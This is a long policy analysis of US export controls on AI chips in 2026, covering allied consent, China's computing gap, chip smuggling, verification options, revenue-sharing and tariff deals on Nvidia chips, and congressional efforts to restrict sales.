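A warning to other governments is most relevant to consent. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists possible consequences for them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. People and companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

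### The answers from Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Two days after BIS filed the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said the ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once it understood the requirements. But he also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and that "we cannot simply accuse."

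By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that Malaysia lacked the records it needed to enforce the American rules. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for the importers' names. The request matters because BIS had threatened to punish governments that tolerate evasion before giving Malaysia the information it needed to detect it.

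On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described Malaysia's position in its wider talks with Washington. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he accepted a condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He did not expect the American condition to cause problems, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

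Singapore's response was cooler. Its ministries at first said only that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against companies that used Singapore to get round them and could help American officials check how companies there use their chips.

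It had done so before. In June 2025 BIS officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the United States was investigating for possibly evading the controls. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

Wong also disputed the impression that large numbers of chips enter Singapore. According to 2025 figures cited in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Most went directly to other countries without entering Singapore. The two governments have agreed to work out arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

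Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has endorsed the American policy towards China, but both have made its export controls easier to apply. Singapore has agreed to help with inspections, partly to protect its reputation as a place to do business. Malaysia has told companies to obey a rule it had no part in writing. Either government could have resisted by telling its companies to ignore American export controls, as Britain did in 1982.

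### China's version of the rule

In October 2025 China adopted rules that closely resembled the American ones. They required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made products, such as magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. They also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. A Japanese factory that used a little Chinese dysprosium in its magnets might have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to a German motor maker. China would generally have refused licences for foreign military users, and would have reviewed sales for advanced chip production case by case.

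Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called this a "global supply-chain power grab". That description seems accurate, but it also fits the American foreign direct product rule. China's minimum was 0.1 per cent of a product's value, while the American rule of December 2024 on chip-making machines has no minimum. China had been preparing for some time. CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that added to China's economic weapons, including a close copy of the US Entity List.

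In November 2025 China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The 0.1 per cent test had not yet taken effect. China did not give up its claim of authority by suspending the rules, just as the United States kept its claim over foreign-made chips when it repealed the three tiers.

An American official who wants to condemn the Chinese rules and keep the US ones must identify a relevant difference between them. Agreement among states is more promising than purpose, since each government says it is protecting its security and each doubts the other's explanation. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted controls similar to the American ones, while China announced its rules alone. This argument works for controls on chip-making machines, but not for the foreign direct product rule as such, because no ally has a meaningful equivalent, or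 for the November 2026 rule, which the United States also announced alone. Where other governments did adopt similar controls, the argument depends on whether they were free to refuse.

### Whether consent under pressure counts

Counting the states that join sanctions can overstate how many agree with them, as South Korea's part in the sanctions on Iran suggests. South Korea had been friendly with Iran for decades and bought large amounts of its oil. After the United States ended its last sanctions exemption for these purchases in 2019, about $7 billion of Iran's money was frozen in South Korean banks. In a chapter summarised by Gordon, Deokjun Ha argues that South Korea joined the sanctions because the United States, its main ally, pressed it to, and concludes that joining a sanctions alliance does not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

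South Korea's restrictions on trade with Iran mostly showed how much it needed the United States. An outside observer might have taken them as independent support for the policy from one more democracy. The same caution applies to any count of the governments that now comply with the chip controls.

The law is more tolerant of economic pressure than of military threats. A treaty is void if one state forced another to sign it by illegally threatening to use armed force. When governments negotiated that rule in the late 1960s, some wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too, as Dupont recounts, but the conference instead adopted a declaration condemning such pressure. If Malaysia signed an agreement on chips because it feared losing American investment, the agreement would normally bind it.

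Consent given under pressure does not always lose its moral value either. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their work towards nuclear weapons, and few people now think the result illegitimate. But those governments were giving up something that nearly every other country had renounced or was being asked to renounce. With the chip rules, the United States asks Malaysia to police its data centres to help enforce a policy that applies to Malaysian companies but exempts American ones.

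What a government would lose by refusing helps show whether its agreement was coerced. If Malaysia refuses American terms and can no longer buy American chips, the United States has bargained hard, but it has withheld only goods that, world trade rules aside, it was free to withhold. If Malaysia refuses and the United States restricts imports of Malaysian furniture or rubber gloves, Malaysia loses trade that has nothing to do with chips and that WTO rules protect. The November rule threatens both kinds of loss. A similar threat of import restrictions against an EU member would come close to the EU's legal definition of coercion.

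The changes a government secured are also evidence of how freely it agreed. Japan kept its freedom to grant licences, and the Netherlands regained control of ASML's licensing. Both used their own laws, and neither copied the whole American system. Anwar has refused conditions on Chinese investors, so Malaysia is not simply following orders, but he accepted the other condition, saying he had no alternative. South Korea's and Taiwan's compliance is the hardest to interpret because both depend on American protection.

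On this evidence, agreement gives real support to the Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines, within the limits those governments set. It gives much less support to the American claim over chips made in Taiwan, and hardly any yet to the data-centre rule. The United States could strengthen its case by letting host governments help write the security standards, sharing the names that Johari asked for, and exempting any company that met the standards, wherever it was based. Governments would then have actual terms to accept, and any that still refused would be disagreeing about the danger.

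## Are the chip controls proportionate to what they achieve?

Even if every ally agreed that Chinese AI was dangerous, the chip controls might do more harm than good. A WTO panel would not weigh the harm against the good, because under the 2019 ruling each state decides for itself whether a security measure is necessary. But when a government restricts people's rights, courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether a milder one would serve it about as well, and whether the gain justifies the harm.

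US officials have described the aim of the chip controls in different ways, from keeping AI out of weapons programmes to holding as large a lead as possible. Whatever the aim, the controls work by leaving China with less computing power than it would otherwise have.

### China's shortage of computing power

AI chips differ widely in power, so researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

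*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so Cottier and Bye used the cooling units on and around the buildings to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They took blurred, coloured fans in an image as a sign that a building was running. From Huawei's chip sales, and assuming four months between sale and installation, they inferred that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B.

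That gives Horinger about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the range is only about 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and thought only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

National estimates show a smaller gap. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put US computing capacity at about seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put it at nine times. The gap in new production is wider, because much of China's computing power comes from American chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on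 Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

Export controls explain part of Huawei's difficulty, especially those on chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, which also published the Horinger estimate, expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundred times as much total computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provide, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's total.

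Even without the controls, China would probably have lagged in chip-making, but it could have bought far more American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if American companies sold China three million H200s in 2026, those chips would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The sale would also more than double China's entire stock, which was probably just under two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On this evidence, the controls clearly reduce China's computing power.

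### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese data centres

The gap in finished models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, it gives the first day a closed model reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

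The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Both figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Wang puts the American lead at 6 to 9 months.

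A sevenfold gap in computing power is compatible with a lag of months because both sides are growing so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. If both rates apply in both countries, each country's effective computing power grows 3.3 × 4, or about 13-fold, a year. A country with a seventh as much as its rival then reaches the same level after a delay of

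log 7 ÷ log 13.2 ≈ 0.75 years

or about nine months. With a ninth as much, the delay is about ten months.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that Chinese engineers learn of each improvement as soon as American engineers do, and that both countries spend the same share of their computing power on training. A Chinese developer can shorten the delay by using more of its chips for one large training run and fewer for serving customers. Distillation may shorten it further.

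The same formula casts doubt on the larger hopes for the controls. At these growth rates, the United States would have the three-year lead in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen only if China had about one 2,300th of American computing power. Nobody expects the controls to create a gap that large. They could still produce a three-year lead if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a small head start would then grow.

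Computing power also matters after training. Parrack argues that a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. A country that could run nine times as many copies as a rival with equally good models would then have a large advantage. This supports the argument that the controls prevent military dominance more than the argument that they keep dangerous abilities out of China's hands, because a few copies of a model that can break into banks may be enough to do serious damage. The controls' main benefit against that danger is to give banks a few more months to repair their software.

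### Smuggled and rented chips

Many American chips reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and blended the results. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as leaving legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and officials detect between 10 and 80 per cent. This gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China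 by the likely volume each sells, which gave about 700,000.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI modelled part of its own method on the CNAS work. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or their sales, the error probably affects all three estimates.

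The alleged diversion cases vary widely in size. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said a fake property company in Tampa had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $2.5 billion of equipment. By Epoch AI's count, the Supermicro case and the suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in all diversion allegations. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000.

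These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its rule that month was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models two possible scenarios. In one, Washington makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the limits on smuggling and rental and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The table shows how many times larger US computing capacity would be than the total available to Chinese companies.

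| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rental through US companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, how well China's own factories do matters about as much as American policy. If they do badly, strict enforcement leaves the gap more than three times as wide as the looser policy does, a difference equal to about a year of growth at the rate Emberson found. The difference shrinks to about five months of growth if the factories do well. Rhodium thinks the United States will most likely take an inconsistent middle course between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

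### What milder measures could verify

A ban on sales to a whole country is easy to run because BIS needs to know only where a chip is going and who owns the buyer. It does not have to tell a hospital from a weapons laboratory. A milder measure requires officials to make distinctions of that kind, so its usefulness depends on what they can check.

End-user rules would spare most civilians, but officials must identify the real buyer. The Tampa case shows how cheaply someone can set up a front company. BIS can also be slow. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, and Rhodium cites reports that the listing had stalled for months.

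A volume limit works even if officials know little about the buyer or do not trust it. A thousand H100s for the hospital network in Chengdu would add about 0.05 per cent to China's computing power, so the army would gain very little even if it got the whole order. BIS would also need a national cap, since many small orders add up, but a cap of 100,000 chips would limit the increase in China's 2025 stock to about 5 per cent. A volume limit seems the most promising way to protect Chinese hospitals and universities. Its weakness is that the Chinese government could allocate the chips to its own priorities once they arrived.

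Location checks are better suited to other countries. A server in a known place sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within eight milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,400 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. That rules out Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves little, since networks cause delays, but officials could investigate chips that kept replying slowly or stopped replying.

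Congress may soon require something of this kind. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among methods such as location signals and on-site audits.

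The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, which includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold their final votes as of 9 December.

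The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could carry them out (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing, so his account is helpful but not conclusive.

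The March text calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. One of Epoch AI's cases suggests that even a site visit may not help. A broker placed a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips among those allegedly smuggled.

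A location check also cannot reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese developer could rent a thousand H100s in Johor, and the check would correctly show that they were all in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

| Measure | What officials can verify | What they would miss |
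|---|---|---|
| Ban on a whole country | The destination and the buyer's ownership | Smuggling through other countries |
| End-user rules | Whether the buyer is on a list | Front companies and later resale |
| Volume limits | How many chips exporters sold | Who uses them after delivery |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is renting it |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who is renting chips, if the documents are honest | What the customer does with them |

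The case for milder measures is much stronger in Malaysia or Brazil than in China. If a location check places a chip in Malaysia, it has probably not been smuggled to Beijing, and an honest cloud company can check its customers. Together, the two checks would address most of the diversion risk that BIS cites for requiring licences there. In China, a location check would show only that the chip was somewhere in the country. Officials would have to rely on inspections, which China might not allow, or limit exports to so few chips that diversion would not matter.

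### Who bears the cost

Losses to American companies are easiest to measure, and so far they have been modest. The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. In the next quarter, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But its data-centre computing revenue was $33.8 billion, 1 per cent less than in the previous quarter and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so the US controls do not account for all of Nvidia's later losses.

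Nvidia can also sell most of its advanced chips to other buyers. The Institute for Progress argues that the factories, memory and packaging needed for every leading AI chip were so scarce in 2026 that some customers offered double the normal price to secure supplies. Making H200s for China would therefore mean making fewer chips for other customers, most of them probably American. The shortage keeps the cost of the controls low, but if supply caught up with demand, each refused order would be a lost sale.

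ASML's large sales to China in 2023 are better evidence of how much business allied companies could lose to the controls than of how much they have already lost, partly because Chinese companies were stocking up that year.

The controls harm Chinese civilians partly by raising chip prices. Epoch AI notes that smuggled equipment can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A thousand H100s cost about $25 million at the prices in its case list, so the Chengdu hospitals might pay an extra $12 million to $25 million for them on the black market. Selling these chips is legal in China, but a small university may not be able to afford them.

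Estimates of smuggled chips and lost revenue do not measure how many patients were diagnosed later, or how many research projects never started, because of the controls. Researchers could study this by comparing Chinese universities that bought many advanced chips before October 2022 with similar ones that had planned to buy them just afterwards. Without such evidence, neither side can say whether the civilian harm is small.

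The controls create uncertainty and paperwork for third countries. Under the November 2026 rule, a data-centre operator has to know who ultimately owns its large customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the control still applies when the operator builds a chip into a foreign-made system, however small a part it is. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

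A company refused American chips cannot easily turn to Huawei. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply. This weakens, at least for now, the warning that American controls will let Chinese suppliers take over foreign markets. It also means a refusal harms a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer more than it would if Huawei's chips were available.

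### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics of the controls think they will do the most harm later, when China no longer needs American chips. Chinese developers are already becoming less dependent on them. According to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

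Training is the harder test, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them.

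Forecasts of Chinese production differ partly because they cover different components. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Each processor also needs memory, and China is further behind in producing that. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories make more memory, so this obstacle may not last.

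It is hard to tell how much of this effort the controls caused. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and its restrictions on the H20 suggest that it wants to reduce its dependence even when the United States is willing to sell. This is evidence against the claim that more sales would keep China buying American chips. But DeepSeek has a much stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work if it cannot count on getting Nvidia's.

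### What would change each side's mind

Rhodium traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls think this work may soon be fully automated, which could make a temporary lead decisive. They also want American companies to limit their own speed, which they think the country can risk only if China is slower too. If they are right, a nine-month delay could be worth tens of billions of dollars in lost sales.

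Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is among those who see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. If they are right, the nine-month advantage is temporary, and the United States is giving up revenue and influence to get it. Opponents of the controls add that the United States is giving its rival a reason to build an industry that Washington cannot control.

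Supporters of the chip controls should become less confident if AI takes over most AI research and Chinese models still stay only a few months behind. The same applies if strict enforcement widens the gap in computing power for several years but not the gap in models, or if Chinese memory production grows much faster than Epoch AI expects.

Opponents of the controls should reconsider if Huawei's output keeps falling relative to Nvidia's despite heavy Chinese investment, because the controls would then be delaying China's self-reliance more than encouraging it. They should also reconsider if China keeps turning away American chips that the US has offered without restrictions.

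Evidence that the controls seriously harm patients or researchers should matter to both sides, but it would not necessarily favour ending them, because BIS could instead license small orders from hospitals and universities under a national cap. This would have very little effect on the lead that supporters want to protect.

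## Are the controls security measures or bargaining tools?

So far BIS has made its largest exceptions for Chinese internet companies, not for hospitals. Since 2025 the US government has agreed to let Chinese customers buy two of Nvidia's restricted chips, and each time it asked for a share of the revenue. It also suspended a rule on Chinese firms as part of a trade truce. Foreign governments and companies that lose business because of the controls have more reason to accept the loss if the controls limit a danger than if Washington will drop them for a good enough offer.

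### The H20 and the 15 per cent

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fit the 2023 limits. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The worry was reasonable, because the H20's fast memory makes it good at running trained models even though its processor is slow.

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration reversed the H20 control about three months later. The chip had not changed, and BIS announced no finding that the danger had passed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to rely on American technology, which is at least partly a security argument. But he also said the sales were part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called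 the control a negotiating chip that the United States had used in that spring's trade talks.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had bargained him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete, in which case there was little reason to restrict it. But if the chip was still useful in a supercomputer, the payment did nothing to prevent that use.

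The arrangement raised very little money. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. The government's 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 million.

### Charging for an export licence

The payment may also have been illegal. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may still charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. Congress once made exporters pay 0.125 per cent of the value of their cargo towards harbour upkeep. The Supreme Court unanimously struck this down in 1998 because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses the harbour. A share of Nvidia's revenue is even less related to BIS's cost of reviewing an application.

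The government's best answer is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to Shenzhen is not exported from any American state. The government could also argue that the companies agreed to pay, though they needed the permission they were paying for.

The second legal objection applies whatever route the chip takes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The applicant pays the 15 per cent in order to get the licence, so the government would be drawing a thin distinction if it said that the payment was a condition of the sale and not a fee for the application.

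Both objections are hard to bring before a court because anyone who sues has to show that the payment harmed them. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but they had accepted the deal. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation setting out the payment, so outsiders had no official text to examine.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

The Entity List applied only to the firms it named, so a listed firm could often buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced its rare-earth rules. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce, under which China suspended those rules and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a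 year.

In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the earlier dates and BIS's legal powers but no security reason. BIS thought it too risky to supply these subsidiaries freely in October 2025, allowed it in November 2025, and will forbid it again in January 2027 unless the two governments agree otherwise, and nothing about the subsidiaries explains that timetable.

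The exchange can still be defended on security grounds. American arms makers need Chinese rare earths for fighter jets and missiles, so the United States gave up one security measure to protect another. Governments openly make similar trades in arms control treaties, and this does not show that the missiles they give up were never meant for defence.

However, the truce covers much more than military supplies. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), an account of the leaders' September meeting, reports that Bessent thought China was on track to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but behind on other farm goods. The two sides extended the truce by two months and left technology restrictions, tariffs and farm purchases to the next round of talks. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the United States suspended the affiliates rule to obtain magnets or to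 sell soybeans.

China trades its own security controls in the same way. It will keep some of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Trading its controls weakens China's standing to complain about the American ones, but it does not help a Malaysian or Dutch company that bears the cost of the American controls.

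### The terms for the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and BIS published the rule in January 2026. Kumar's article in Völkerrechtsblog lists the main conditions, which differ widely in what they contribute to security.

| Condition | What it does for security |
|---|---|
| A cap on shipments to China, set at half of what the maker ships to US customers | Limits the total, but the limit rises with American sales |
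| Testing by an independent laboratory | Confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the rule allows |
| Checks on the customer | Make diversion to the army harder, if exporters carry them out well |
| A 25 per cent tariff | Nothing, beyond making the chips dearer |

The cap is far looser than the volume limit that could let hospitals buy chips at little risk. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, which would increase the computing power China had at the end of 2025 by about a quarter. Because the cap is based on American sales, it mainly ensures that American customers do not go short, whereas a security cap would depend on what the Chinese armed forces could do with the chips.

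The tariff avoids some of the legal trouble with the 15 per cent share, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect the tariff. But American customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, and a duty the government keeps on goods that are only passing through is close to a tax on exporting them. The tariff also relies on the 1962 law used for the steel tariffs, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it is hard to see how importing chips bound for China does that.

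Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 25 per cent tariff on those sales would raise $600 million, and even if sales continued at that rate, it would bring in only about 0.05 per cent of federal revenue, so raising money was probably not the main aim. The tariff may have mattered more as a way to present the sales to American voters as a good deal.

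Beijing then restricted imports of the H200, and AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's sales for the quarter would cover only about 100,000 chips at roughly $25,000 each, so most of the 600,000 were either unsold or sold earlier. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, without explaining why.

### Congress tries to take back the decision

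The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded to the H200 rule within a week, passing the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. According to Kumar, that version of the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual licences.

Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that by July lawmakers were moving to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing condemned this. The terms reported in December are milder. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months and a 30-day window in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. The Act is now part of the defence bill, which was not yet law on 9 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill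 adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The Act would make the Blackwell ban harder to trade away, because a president cannot waive a statute in a negotiation unless Congress has allowed it. The 30-day window is a weaker check. Congress has a similar window for major arms sales but has never used it to block one, since the president can veto its resolution. But the administration would have to tell Congress about each licence before granting it, and members could ask what the United States was getting in return.

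The same legislators could also give way to commercial pressure. Faisal recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill.

### The dispute of November 2026

Meanwhile, the administration was arguing over whether to act against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, especially Megaspeed in Singapore. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, and that the Commerce Department held back each time. At the November meeting, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the defence secretary and the trade representative all wanted to act. Lutnick warned that this would start a trade war, and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared.

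This account relies on six unnamed people, at least some of whom were plainly angry with Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. But the public record supports the main point, because BIS attributed its mid-November rule on rented chips to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, read this as a sign that Commerce had been forced to publish the rule.

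Hours after the rule came out, Trump told reporters that one view was that the US should avoid insulting China and the other was that it should do whatever was necessary. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he said. A White House spokesperson said the rule would help advanced chips reach American AI firms instead of Chinese shell companies, which is a commercial reason as well as a security one.

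China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it departed from what the two countries had agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Beijing apparently thought, understandably, that the truce limited new controls, since over the previous year Washington had suspended one security rule under the truce and then extended the suspension.

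Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The meeting was friendly, but EconoTimes found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump seemed willing to let American companies sell less advanced chips while he continued to restrict the most advanced ones. The new rule took effect on the second day of the summit, and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List four days later. So the meeting did not change the controls, and Trump did not give up the new rule as a concession to Xi.

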